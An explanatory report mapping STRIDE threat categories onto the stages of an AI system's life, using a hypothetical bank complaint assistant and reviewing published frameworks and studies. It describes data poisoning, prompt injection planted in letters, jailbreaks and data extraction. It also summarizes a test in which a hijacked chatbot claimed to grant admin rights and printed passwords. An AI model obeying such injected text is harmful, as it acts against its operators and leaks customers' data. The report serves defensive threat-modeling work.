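# Mapping STRIDE Threat Categories to the Stages of an AI System's Life, from Inception to Retirement

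## STRIDE and the life cycle of an AI system

STRIDE is a list of six kinds of security threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Software engineers use it for threat modeling, which means working out, from a description of a system, what could go wrong with its security and what to do about it. The list dates from 1999 and was written with operating systems, mail servers and office software in mind. An AI system has the same kinds of parts as those products (programs, files, accounts, network connections), and usually also a model whose behavior comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Somebody collects that data months before the system has any users, and copies of the data can remain after people stop using the system. Some security teams therefore ask when in a system's life a threat arises, as well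 as which part of the system it affects.

Threat modeling has no single accepted form. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack distinguished approaches that start from the assets to protect, the likely attackers, or the software. Microsoft's engineers start from the software. They draw the system, list the threats to each part, choose a remedy for each threat, and check that the drawing still matches the finished code. In *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues wrote that the purpose is to find and correct security problems in the design. They acknowledged that threat modeling cannot yet prove a design secure, because parts that are safe alone can become unsafe when combined.

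### The six categories

In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) proposed STRIDE for all of Microsoft's products. The paper ran in an internal company journal, and Shostack recalls in *20 Years of STRIDE* that the public could not read it for more than a decade. Kohnfelder and Garg distinguished three terms that people often use interchangeably. A threat is any possible event, malicious or not, that would have a bad effect on the system. A vulnerability is the flaw that makes the event possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw. For example, the possibility that a stranger could read a bank customer's letter is a threat. A web page that never checks who is asking is the vulnerability, and typing another customer's number into the address bar is the attack. Including events that are not malicious matters for AI because a model can show private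 text to a user who never tried to get it.

Each STRIDE category is the violation of one desirable property. The table follows the pairing that Shostack (2007) drew up in *STRIDE chart* to teach Microsoft's developers. The table's altered-grade example comes from RIT's course slides, *Threat Modeling*, and its pizza example comes from University of Minnesota course slides.

| Category | Property violated | Meaning | Everyday example |
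|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating someone or something else | A caller pretends to be from the bank and asks for a PIN |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code without permission | A student changes a B to an A in the school's records |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | A customer denies having ordered a pizza |
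| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone with no right to see it | A clerk puts a customer list on a public web page |
| Denial of service | Availability | Denying or degrading service to users | Pranksters keep a shop's only phone line busy |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gaining abilities without permission | A guest on a shared computer gains administrator rights |

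The meaning of repudiation has shifted a little. Kohnfelder and Garg called it "repudiability" and described a user who does something illegal that nobody can trace. Shostack's chart emphasizes the denial. Under the older wording, a system without an audit log (a record of who did what, when and to what) has the problem even if nobody ever lies about what they did. The 1999 examples fit that reading, since they include a system that keeps no record of failed logins and one that keeps no record of who opened or deleted a file.

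STRIDE's categories overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* warns that the list is not a rigorous classification, since an intruder who gains higher privileges can go on to tamper with data. Hernan and colleagues found the same overlap in a fictional sales system. An attacker who removes a computer from the list of approved machines stops a salesperson from filing sales, which could count as denial of service. Hernan and colleagues classified it as tampering and advised readers not to worry about the terminology. That is sensible advice for someone looking for threats, but it means that counts of threats by category depend partly on the habits of whoever classified them.

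Even so, STRIDE has remained in use. The University of Wisconsin's *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025) teaches it to students, and other authors have adapted it to machine learning.

### A bank's complaint assistant

A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it uses to turn an input text into an output. A training program computes the weights from examples, called the training data. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training that fits existing weights to a narrower task. A retrieval index is a searchable store of documents outside the weights. A program fetches relevant passages from it and adds them to the model's input.

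A hypothetical bank wants help answering complaints, so it downloads an open-weight model, one whose publisher lets anyone copy the weights. It fine-tunes the model on 200,000 complaint letters and builds a retrieval index of its policies and past replies. When a new letter arrives, a complaint handler pastes it into the assistant. The assistant looks up related passages, feeds them to the model along with the letter, and shows the handler a draft reply. It also logs every prompt. The bank retrains the model each month on new letters and replaces the whole system after three years. If each retraining saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights at that point) and nobody deletes any, the bank will have about 36 by then.

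Several attacks on such a system have no close equivalent in the software of 1999:

- Data poisoning is planting data in a training set so that the trained model misbehaves.
- Prompt injection is supplying text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, such as a sentence hidden in a complaint letter.
- Evasion is altering an input, often slightly, so that a model misjudges it.
- Training data extraction is getting a model to reproduce examples from its training. It relies on memorization, a model's storing of particular examples closely enough to reproduce them.
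- Membership inference is working out from a model's behavior whether a given record was in its training data.
- Model extraction is copying a model's abilities by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers.

### Data flow diagrams and STRIDE per element

To apply STRIDE, an engineer first draws a data flow diagram. It has four kinds of element: external entities, which are people and systems outside the designers' control; processes, which are running code; data stores, which hold data at rest; and data flows, which are arrows showing where data moves. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, which separate areas with different privileges. According to Shostack, a typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements.

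Microsoft's teams at first went through each diagram and asked about every threat category for every element, which turned out to be haphazard. In an unpublished internal study, Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard then analyzed known flaws and found that each kind of element tends to attract its own threats. The resulting rule is called STRIDE per element. Part of its logic follows from the definitions. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* gives the example of a data store, which only holds data and runs at no privilege level, so nobody can elevate its privileges.

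| Kind of element | Threats under the rule | In the bank's system |
|---|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | Customers, complaint handlers, engineers, the model's publisher, the bank's document system |
| Process | All six | Intake job for letters, training job, indexing job, assistant service, log viewer |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service; also repudiation if it holds logs | Letter archive, training set, model store, retrieval index, prompt log |
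| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | Letters coming in, weights from the publisher, letters to the training job, passages to the assistant, prompts, drafts, log entries |

Published versions of the rule differ over data stores. Hernan and colleagues gave them three threats and left out repudiation. The Microsoft post that explains why nobody can elevate a data store's privileges lists repudiation as a fourth. In his account of the company's practice, and again in *Threat Trees* (2014), Shostack tied repudiation to stores that hold logs. Logs are the usual defense against repudiation, so an intruder can target them by deleting entries or by flooding the store with so many that the real ones disappear. At the bank, only the prompt log is subject to this fourth threat. If the bank had kept no log, the diagram would contain no such store, and an engineer would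 have to find the gap by considering repudiation for the assistant service or its users.

Applying the rule to the bank yields ten threats for the five external entities, 30 for the five processes and 16 for the five stores. That makes 56, and each arrow in the diagram adds three more. Even the tiny diagram in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* produced at least 18 threats. Most threats on such a list turn out to be trivial, and the main task is to decide which are not.

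The bank's diagram has four trust boundaries:

- between the public and the bank, where customers' letters come in;
- between the publisher and the bank, where the weights come in;
- between the complaint handlers' computers and the assistant service;
- between the training environment and the live service, which run under different accounts.

Text from outside a bank can reach its model through both prompts and training data. When a stranger writes to the bank, the bank files the letter, a handler pastes it into a prompt, and within a month it may be part of the training set. A diagram that showed only the live service would miss the training route.

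Hernan and colleagues also offered simple tests of whether a diagram is complete. One is that data should not flow into a store that nobody reads. A first sketch of the bank's system would probably fail this test, because the assistant writes to the prompt log and it is easy to forget that anyone will want to read it. The log viewer, the engineers who use it, and the access rights they need all belong on the diagram.

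Shostack did not claim that the rule applies universally. It reflects the flaws for which Microsoft issues updates, and he pointed out that it omits the pairing "information disclosure by external entity", which would describe some privacy problems well. An example is when a complaint handler reads a neighbor's letter and gossips about it.

Another limit directly affects AI. Microsoft's engineers regarded the threats to a design as permanent, as long as the diagram is accurate and the design does not change. The bank's diagram may stay the same for three years, but every month the training job changes the training set and the weights, which changes what the assistant does and what it could reveal. At retirement, the handlers leave and the service stops, but the data stores may still be full. A description of the system's life cycle supplies what a single diagram cannot show.

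### The seven stages

The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology* (2022), defines a life cycle as the evolution of a system from conception through retirement. This report uses seven of its stages and shortens the names of three: "design and development" to "development", "verification and validation" to "validation", and "operation and monitoring" to "monitoring". The table draws on the one-line descriptions in Amazon Web Services' *AI lifecycle risk management* and on a more detailed companion standard, ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023).

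| Stage | What people do | What they produce | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Identify needs, goals, risks and feasibility; decide whether to use AI at all | Requirements and a decision to build | Managers approve an assistant based on an open-weight model |
| Development | Design the system, acquire and prepare data, train and tune the model | Data sets, code, weights | Engineers fine-tune on 200,000 letters and build the index |
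| Validation | Test whether the system meets its requirements | Test results and a decision to release | Handlers grade drafts for letters outside the training set |
| Deployment | Release the system into its working environment | A live service, with accounts and credentials | Handlers get access |
| Monitoring | Run the system, log activity, watch performance | Logs, incident reports, measurements | The service logs prompts; engineers check the quality of drafts |
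| Re-evaluation | Judge whether the system still meets its objectives as conditions change | A decision to keep, update or retire it | Engineers review the model and prepare the next retraining |
| Retirement | End the system's use and deal with its parts and data | Disposal records, and whatever the owner keeps | The bank switches to a new system after three years |

The standard has an eighth heading, continuous validation, which its example life cycle ties to systems that keep learning while in use. The companion standard applies it to other systems too, because the world can change even when the model does not. *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unchanged adoption of that companion standard, describes checks for data drift, a growing difference between the inputs the model receives and those it learned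 from, and concept drift, a change in what counts as the right output. Engineers record the results in a validation log and decide whether to retrain the model. Here, continuous validation counts as part of monitoring.

The stages are groups of activities and need not happen in a fixed order. A team returns from validation to development when a test fails. During re-evaluation, a team may repeat development and deployment many times. The bank does so every month, so over three years it goes through the middle stages about 36 times, but through inception and retirement only once. Different organizations can also own different stages. The publisher of the open-weight model developed and tested it long before the bank's inception stage, and the bank sees little of that work beyond the finished weights.

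Retirement ends a system's intended use, whether the owner then deletes, archives, transfers or publishes its parts. For ordinary software, disposal mostly concerns the system itself. The companion standard extends it to all the data involved, which may need thorough disposal for security or privacy, and also requires the owner to follow any rules on how long to keep records. These two duties can conflict. The bank's prompt log holds private details from customers' complaints, which is a reason to delete it, but it may also be the only record of what the assistant drafted for whom. The Australian Government's *Decommission* guidance distinguishes decommissioning a whole system from smaller events during its life, such as retiring a single model or data set. Under that distinction, the bank retires a model every month, when a new checkpoint replaces the old one, and each time someone has to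 decide what happens to the old copy.

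## What the six threat categories mean for data and models

STRIDE per element treats the bank's model weights like any other file in a data store. But once the assistant service loads that file, the weights determine what the service writes. An outsider can change the assistant's behavior, or learn about its training data, without opening the file. Researchers have therefore rewritten the six definitions for machine learning, and their versions differ.

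### Two sets of definitions

Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, restated the six security properties in terms of a model's data, inputs and outputs. They call their method STRIDE-AI and first presented it in a 2021 conference paper, *STRIDE-AI*. A separate framework with the same name, presented by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) in *STRIDE-AI*, redefines the threats instead of the properties, mainly for language models.

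| Category | Property to protect, according to Mauri and Damiani | Threat, according to Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Users can verify that an output came from the model | Impersonating a model, for example with a fake service that collects prompts |
| Tampering | No unauthorized party can change or add to the information a model uses or produces | Poisoning the training data or the model |
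| Repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced a given output | Losing the means to trace an output, for example by disabling logs |
| Information disclosure | Using the model exposes only its input and output | Recovering training data by querying the model |
| Denial of service | The model's outputs are useful and clearly differ from random noise | Exhausting computing resources with costly inputs |
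| Elevation of privilege | Only authorized parties can submit inputs and receive outputs | Bypassing the model's safety training |

The versions differ most in the last two rows. If a complaint handler jailbreaks the assistant, persuading it to write something its safety training forbids, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz would record an elevation of privilege. Mauri and Damiani's authorization property would still hold, because the handler is an authorized user. If someone poisons the training set so badly that the drafts come out as gibberish, the service has lost its availability by Mauri and Damiani's definition, even though it still responds promptly and uses no extra computing power.

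Microsoft's early guidance on AI changed the data flow diagram more than the definitions of the threat categories. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* advises engineers to assume that attackers have compromised both the training data and its supplier, and to include training data stores in the analysis. It ranks data poisoning as the greatest security threat in machine learning because engineers lack standard ways to detect it. Following the paper's advice would add a fifth trust boundary to the bank's diagram, between the letter archive and the training set.

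### From assets to threats

Mauri and Damiani start from assets, the things of value that a system uses or produces. They work through 18 kinds, including raw data, trained models and hardware designs. To find out how each could go wrong, they borrow failure mode and effects analysis, a technique that began in the military and spread to aerospace and other industries. It leads an analyst through four steps:

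1. List what each asset should do and what it must not do.
2. Note which functions of other assets it depends on.
3. Identify the defects that could make it fail, called failure modes, with their causes and effects.
4. Decide which security property each failure violates, and read off the STRIDE threat paired with that property.

The bank's engineers hold back some letters to check the model during training. Engineers often stop training when errors on such validation data start to rise, because this suggests that the model is fitting its training examples too closely. Mauri and Damiani point out that even one altered validation item may cause a false rise and cut the training short. That failure violates integrity, so the threat is tampering. If the half-trained model is useless, availability suffers too, and the analyst adds denial of service.

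The analyst's judgment goes into choosing the property, because the threat then follows automatically. Mauri and Damiani's own tables show how much that choice can vary. Their general tables assign denial of service to 13 of the 18 assets and repudiation to only one, the deployed model, but their worked example also applies repudiation to three data streams. The general entry for labeled training data lists authenticity and integrity but omits confidentiality. An analyst who relied on that entry for the bank's 200,000 letters would miss the disclosure threat unless they found it in another entry, such as the one for deployed models.

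The omission is odd, because Mauri and Damiani define confidentiality for a training set carefully. Suppose a model *F* is trained on a set *f*, and a second model *F′* is trained on *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}, where a random entry *r* replaces an entry *e*. The training set is confidential if, for any *e*, observing *F* reveals the same information about *e* as observing *F′*. For the bank, nobody could learn more about a customer's letter from the assistant than from a version trained without it.

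A nearest-neighbor model fails this test completely. It classifies a new case by finding the most similar training example and copying its label, so whoever receives the model to run it also receives the training set. The definition is harder to apply to other models because it includes no tolerance. Changing one example will usually change a trained model a little, and engineers have to decide how much change is too much.

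### Signed readings and flipped labels

Mauri and Damiani tried their method on a system that predicts equipment failures for Lightsource, a European solar energy company. Sensors at the power stations send readings to a data logger, a card that signs them cryptographically. Lightsource's computers forward the readings to a platform called TOREADOR, which trains the model and returns its predictions. Before forwarding training data, they add labels, the answers the model should learn to give.

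An attacker could tamper with this training data by injecting false readings or by flipping the labels on genuine ones. Mauri and Damiani rule out false readings because the signatures protect against them. The signatures do not protect the labels, though, because Lightsource adds those after the logger has signed the readings. The bank could have the same gap. Its model learns from both the letter and the reply that a handler writes later, and verifying every letter on arrival would not protect the reply.

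Mauri and Damiani then scored three threats with DREAD, which averages ratings out of ten for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Tampering with the training data scored 4.4, and spoofing one of the two platforms scored 4.0. The highest score, 5.2, was for an intruder who slows the model until its predictions arrive too late, for instance by moving it from a graphics processor to an ordinary one. Mauri and Damiani classified this as tampering, although it harms availability. They acknowledge that DREAD ratings are subjective and can be inconsistent, so gaps of a point or less mean little.

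The method has had little further testing. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) points out that analysts must do the mapping by hand and that the method's evaluation covered a single case without outside users. The paper's tool automates part of the work. An engineer draws the system with 72 ready-made symbols for AI assets, and the program looks up known threats to each one.

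### A chatbot and 50 hostile prompts

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their framework on a chatbot that resembles the bank's assistant. It ran on Llama-3-8b, a small open-weight model, in an isolated test environment. The chatbot answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They used 50 hostile prompts, ten each of five kinds: direct jailbreaks, commands split into harmless-looking pieces, manipulation of the context, role-play, and instructions hidden in retrieved documents. They ran each prompt three times, 150 runs in all, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Two reviewers counted an attack as successful if the chatbot strayed from its task, revealed its hidden instructions or produced prohibited content.

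At first, 80% of the attacks succeeded. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz then stripped markup from the retrieved documents and put markers around each email so the model could distinguish it from instructions. The success rate fell to 15%. The figures look rounded, since 15% of 150 is 22.5. Split commands and role-play still worked 20% of the time.

The experiment is mainly evidence for the two defenses. No comparison group used ordinary STRIDE, so the experiment cannot show whether the new definitions helped anyone find the problem. The study also did not report a further round in which attackers adapted to the defenses. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that a single test chatbot is a narrow basis for general conclusions.

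### Where prompt injection belongs

Suppose a customer hides a sentence in a complaint letter that instructs the assistant to recommend full compensation, and the assistant's draft does so. Tampering describes this attack poorly, because customers may write what they like in their own letters. Tampering would fit if an outsider edited a policy document in the retrieval index. Spoofing fits some versions of the attack, such as an email in the 2026 test that contained text disguised as a system message from the chatbot's operator. But an injected instruction can also work without a false claim about who wrote it.

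Elevation of privilege fits this example best, because the customer has permission to supply text for the bank to read but ends up giving orders to the bank's software. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz also put prompt injection in this category, but they define the category as bypassing safety training. That definition is too narrow for this example, since recommending compensation breaks no safety rule.

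Microsoft (2023) announced three new top-level categories of AI vulnerability. One is inference manipulation, which Microsoft defines as manipulating a model's response to individual requests without modifying the model. According to Cyber Security News, this category includes prompt injection and input perturbation, another name for evasion.

The new category describes a technique, and STRIDE can still describe what the attacker gains. An engineer at the bank could record prompt injection as the technique and elevation of privilege as the threat, then add information disclosure if the assistant can retrieve other customers' letters. What the attacker gains depends on what the model can access. In the 2026 test, the chatbot answered a hostile email by saying it had made the sender an administrator, and it printed a list of passwords. The paper describes no user database connected to the chatbot,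 so the model may have invented both, in which case the attacker changed the chatbot's answer but gained no access.

Evasion can be easier to classify under STRIDE than to foresee. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack described an attack involving altered clinical images as ordinary tampering, but said he would not expect analysts using STRIDE to find such attacks without special training.

### Leaks and errors without an attacker

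Memorization can expose data even without an attack. A handler might ask for an ordinary draft and get one that contains another customer's account number. A threat need not be malicious, so this is information disclosure if the handler has no right to see the number. If the handler has permission to read every letter, disclosure happens only if the draft goes out to the wrong customer.

Under Mauri and Damiani's general definition of confidentiality, using a model must expose nothing beyond its input and output. The account number is part of the output, so the model still satisfies this definition if it is read literally. Their definition for training sets works better here. If the engineers replace that customer's letter with a random one and retrain, the number should disappear from the drafts, so the original model reveals something about the letter, whether or not anyone was looking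 for it.

Wrong answers are harder to classify because tampering and ordinary mistakes can produce the same output. For example, a draft letter might give a customer six months to appeal when the real limit is three. This is tampering if a stranger planted misleading letters in the training set, but an ordinary mistake if an employee forgot to update a policy document.

Microsoft's criteria for ranking AI security flaws cover only intentional, malicious behavior that would lead to a security incident or a fix. Microsoft's design advice in *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* is broader. It recommends that teams also plan for accidents, including users relying on a confident but wrong answer, and take these harms as seriously as technical failures.

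Yajima, Oka and Okubo (2026), in *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation*, applied STRIDE to a data flow diagram of DEFAME, a program that uses a language model to judge whether claims are true. They found every kind of threat except repudiation, but the analysis missed defamation and the spread of misinformation, which can harm other people when a user posts a wrong verdict online. Their own list of 32 risks included these harms because they had designed it to, but it left out general security threats. They recommend using both methods.

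A workable rule is to count a wrong answer as a STRIDE threat if someone could cause it on purpose. The bank's security team would then look for ways to plant misleading letters, and other staff would keep the policy documents up to date. The rule is easier to apply to a design than to an incident, because an investigator who sees only the wrong draft cannot tell whether a misleading letter or an outdated policy document caused it.

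### The objection from probabilistic behavior

A broader objection is that STRIDE assumes deterministic software, in which the same input always gives the same result, but a language model's output can vary from one run to the next. Infosecurity Magazine illustrates the problem by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a standard technique that keeps typed text separate from commands. Prompt injection exploits the model's intended ability to follow instructions in ordinary language, and a complete fix is unlikely. Defenders can therefore give only statistical assurances, with a lot of uncertainty.

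The objection is sound for fixes, as the 15% of attacks that still worked in the 2026 test illustrate, but it is weaker against the categories themselves. STRIDE's categories describe outcomes that can be bad however rarely they occur. If the assistant reveals a customer's letter in one draft out of a thousand, it has still disclosed the letter. But engineers now have to check a remedy differently, by measuring how often it fails.

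Microsoft recommends designing systems on the assumption that the model will sometimes misbehave, and limiting the damage when it does. It recommends giving the model as few permissions as possible, marking outside text as untrusted, checking outputs before they leave the system, requiring human approval for risky actions, and logging who or what was responsible for each action. Several of these controls are conventional, deterministic software. If the bank's retrieval program blocks access to other customers' letters, no wording in a complaint can make the model quote them, unless it memorized them in training.

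Microsoft also rejects the common practice of ranking risks by impact times likelihood, because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions can occur thousands of times a day in a very large service. It instead uses impact to set priorities and likelihood to choose the response, such as automated controls for frequent failures and human review for rare, severe ones. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz multiplied the two, rating prompt injection 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which gave a risk score of 20, or "critical". With the defenses in place, likelihood fell to 2 and the score to 10, or "medium". Under Microsoft's approach, prompt injection would have kept its priority because its impact was still 5. Microsoft's point about scale matters less for the bank, which handles far fewer letters than a global service handles prompts.

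### How many threats analysts find

Well-chosen categories help little if analysts overlook the threats, and experiments with students suggest that they overlook many. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, asked 57 master's students to apply STRIDE to an online newspaper system. In the first two years, ten teams averaged 21 correct threats, 5 incorrect ones and 39 missed. In the third year, four more teams analyzed a version that already had some security controls.

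In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) divided 110 students into teams to study a home monitoring system. Some teams used STRIDE per element, which examines single parts of a system, and others used STRIDE per interaction, which examines pairs of communicating parts. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students, mostly in pairs, but did not count missed threats.

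| Study | Share of reported threats that were correct | Share of applicable threats found | Correct threats per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 81% | 36% | 1.8 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 76% | 31% | 0.5 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per element | About 60% | 62% | 4.4 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per interaction | About 60% | 49% | 3.3 |
| Mbaka and Tuma, per element | 40% | Not measured | 2.5 |
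| Mbaka and Tuma, per interaction | 43% | Not measured | 3.6 |

The studies used different systems and scoring rules, so comparisons between them are rough. Mbaka and Tuma, for example, marked a threat as incorrect if the team did not describe it, and only 7 of one team's 70 threats counted as correct. Within the two comparative experiments, the only statistically significant difference in these overall measures was between 62% and 49% of threats found. Scandariato and colleagues saw no link between the hours a team spent and the number of correct threats it found.

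Students struggled with repudiation in all three studies. In the first, teams reported about as many incorrect repudiation threats as correct ones, often with scenarios too vague to assess. In the two later studies, teams identified fewer repudiation and elevation of privilege threats than other kinds. Mbaka and Tuma suggest that students may not understand how a flaw leads to either one. STRIDE per element also assigns these two categories to fewer kinds of element, which draws less attention to them.

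A long list of threats can miss the important ones. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) describes an industrial case study comparing a technique that considers risk from the start with one that leaves it until the end. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats, with no difference in productivity. The other participants finished early and found more medium- and low-priority threats.

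The three student experiments used conventional software, so they probably overstate how well the same students would do with an AI system. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as missed only if it appeared in a standard catalog of threats to such software, so a team could have overlooked data poisoning without lowering its score.

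## What it means to assign a threat to a stage

In May 2025 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, published a blog post that assigns the STRIDE categories to the stages of an AI system's life. The post does this three times, in a table of example threats, a list of what to watch for at each stage, and a table of recommended controls. The three versions agree on only half of the categories.

| Category | Table of examples | List by stage | Table of controls |
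|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Inception | Inception | Inception |
| Tampering | Development | Development | Development |
| Repudiation | Validation | Validation | Validation |
| Information disclosure | Monitoring | Deployment | Retirement |
| Denial of service | Deployment | Monitoring | Monitoring |
| Elevation of privilege | Re-evaluation | Re-evaluation | Deployment |

Only the table of controls assigns a threat to the retirement stage, namely disclosure through "residual risks". For the re-evaluation stage, the same table lists "drift and new threat vectors", which is not a STRIDE category.

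AWS does not explain the differences, but it says that it chose STRIDE for illustration and that teams must repeat threat modeling at every stage. So the post does not claim that spoofing happens only at inception, although a reader who copies one of the tables into a project plan could easily think it does.

Some of the examples also fit their stages badly. For spoofing at inception, the example is someone with a fake identity who uses the AI system to write phishing emails. At inception the bank's managers are still deciding whether to build an assistant, so an impostor would have no system to use. For repudiation at validation, the example is users who deny having written a prompt when no log exists. The bank's only users at that stage are the handlers who grade test drafts, so a dispute over who wrote what is more likely later, once real letters go out to customers.

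### What ISO/IEC 42001 contains

The post also states that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 uses STRIDE to match threats to stages, but the standard does not prescribe STRIDE. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), as the standard is titled, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and audits. According to its introduction, it avoids specific guidance on management processes and lets organizations combine generally accepted frameworks with their own experience. An organization could therefore choose STRIDE as one of those frameworks.

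The full wording is available in an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Its requirements, list of controls and guidance on the AI life cycle don't mention STRIDE or threat modeling, and neither do the headings in ISO/IEC's table of contents. The AWS post is more accurate where it describes three layers, with the standard at the top, general risk frameworks in the middle, and STRIDE among the technical tools at the bottom.

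For each threat, AWS's list by stage also cites a passage of Annex A, the standard's list of controls. None of the six citations leads to a control against the corresponding threat.

| Stage and threat in AWS's list | Citation | What Annex A has there |
|---|---|---|
| Inception, spoofing | A.8.1 | No control; group A.8 covers information for users and other interested parties |
| Development, tampering | A.9.1 | No control; group A.9 covers responsible use |
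| Validation, repudiation | A.7.1 | No control; group A.7 covers data |
| Deployment, information disclosure | A.5.1 | No control; group A.5 covers impact assessments |
| Monitoring, denial of service | A.10.3 | A control on suppliers |
| Re-evaluation, elevation of privilege | A.8.6 | Nothing; the group ends at A.8.5 |

The controls in groups A.5, A.7, A.8 and A.9 start at ".2", so AWS may have meant the whole group when it wrote ".1". That reading would not help much, because group A.7, for instance, includes a control on recording where data came from, which would suit tampering better than repudiation.

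The table of controls is somewhat better because eight of its 14 citations lead to real controls, though most of these are only loosely related to the threat. For denial of service, for example, AWS cites a control that lets outsiders report a system's adverse impacts. Another citation is to A.6.4, which does not exist. AWS's later announcement, *New compliance guide available*, which shares two authors with the first post, lists the groups correctly.

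The most relevant control for repudiation is A.6.2.8, on event logs, which AWS cites in neither place. The control requires an organization to decide at which stages to keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the system is in use. At the bank, that minimum covers the monitoring stage, but AWS assigns repudiation to validation in all three versions.

The standard's guidance discusses security threats but does not divide them among the stages. It recommends considering them throughout the life cycle and gives the same three examples for both development and monitoring: data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's behavior). It has separate controls for validation, deployment and monitoring but none for retirement. Decommissioning appears in the list of controls only as one of several tasks for which an organization should document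 its staff and their skills.

An organization must also repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. The bank would have to decide whether its monthly retraining counts as a significant change. AWS recommends threat modeling at least once a year and before any new AI function goes live. If the bank did only the yearly review, it would go through about 12 sets of weights between reviews.

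### Introduction, exploitation, detection and harm

AWS's three versions can disagree without any of them being simply wrong, because assigning a threat to a stage can mean at least four things. The stage may be when a weakness enters the system, when an attacker uses it, when somebody notices it, or when it does damage.

Suppose a stranger sends the bank a complaint that quotes an invented earlier reply from the bank, giving customers six months to appeal. The real limit is three months. The program that prepares the training data treats the quotation as a genuine reply. Experiments would have to show whether one letter among 200,000 could change a model's behavior, but suppose this one does.

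- **Introduction, at development.** Engineers add the letter to the training set, and fine-tuning builds the wrong time limit into the weights.
- **Exploitation, at monitoring.** The stranger appeals against a decision that is five months old. The assistant drafts a reply accepting the appeal as on time, and a busy handler sends it.
- **Detection, at re-evaluation.** Before the next retraining, an engineer compares some recent drafts with the bank's policies and notices the wrong limit.
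- **Harm, at retirement.** The bank withdraws the model the same day. Another customer already has a letter promising six months, appeals after four, and finds that the real deadline has passed.

The bank also suffered harm during monitoring, when it accepted an appeal it could have refused. One threat can do damage at several stages, and the last of it may come after the model has stopped running.

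Each meaning is useful for a different decision. To keep bad letters out, the bank's engineers need to screen them where they enter, during development. To catch the letters that get through, they need checks at validation and re-evaluation. They also need to keep the training set, because without it they can't trace a wrong limit back to the letter that caused it. The stage where the harm occurs matters most to whoever has to write to the affected customers.

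Harm is the easiest of the four to leave out of a technical analysis. Help Net Security's *AI Security Map* describes how poisoning may make a model less accurate, which misleads its users and may in turn cause financial loss or safety risks. It adds that technical discussions often don't explore how an attack leads to the eventual harm.

Even the stage at which a weakness was introduced depends on which weakness the analyst means. The wrong time limit entered the weights during development, but the stranger could plant it only because the bank had decided to train on unscreened letters from the public. Managers may have made that decision at inception. The unscreened training set can therefore also count as the weakness, which the stranger exploited during development. Both descriptions are correct, so an analyst has to name the weakness before assigning it to a stage.

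The four meanings also explain some of AWS's choices, because its table of examples uses two meanings without distinguishing them. Its example of disclosure is a model that accidentally learns sensitive data and reproduces it. The model learns the data in development, but the table lists the threat under monitoring, where the harm occurs. The table lists prompt injection under development. An attacker would normally inject prompts into a running system, so development makes sense only as the stage of introduction, when engineers choose a model that cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data.

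All three places for disclosure can be defended in the same way. Users first get access to the model at deployment and see its output during monitoring, and retirement can leave copies behind. Spoofing at inception is harder to defend under any of the four. It makes more sense as planning advice, since managers should decide early how users will prove who they are.

### Google's risk map

Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, part of its Secure AI Framework, separates some of these meanings by marking where each of its 15 risks is introduced, exposed and mitigated. None of the 15 corresponds to repudiation. In October 2024, BetaNews' *Google launches new AI risk assessment tool* described the map alongside a new questionnaire that gives organizations a tailored list of risks.

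Google says data poisoning can be introduced before a system takes in the data, while it processes or trains on them, or while they are in storage. It can be exposed early, when engineers filter the data or evaluate the model, or late, when the model gives wrong or malicious answers. Engineers mitigate it early in development by cleaning the data, controlling access and checking integrity. The poisoned complaint letter fits this description well.

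Marking mitigation separately is an advantage over AWS's tables. Model evasion, for example, is exposed while people use the model, but Google recommends mitigating it during training, tuning and evaluation. A team that filed evasion under monitoring alone might not consider it until the system was live, after the best chance to make the model more robust had passed.

"Exposed" is less precise. Google defines it as where people or systems can recognize or encounter a risk, and the entries use it in several ways:

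- Model theft is exposed when attackers target weak storage or serving systems, which is exploitation.
- Tampering with a model's source code is exposed in the code if somebody discovers it there, which is detection.
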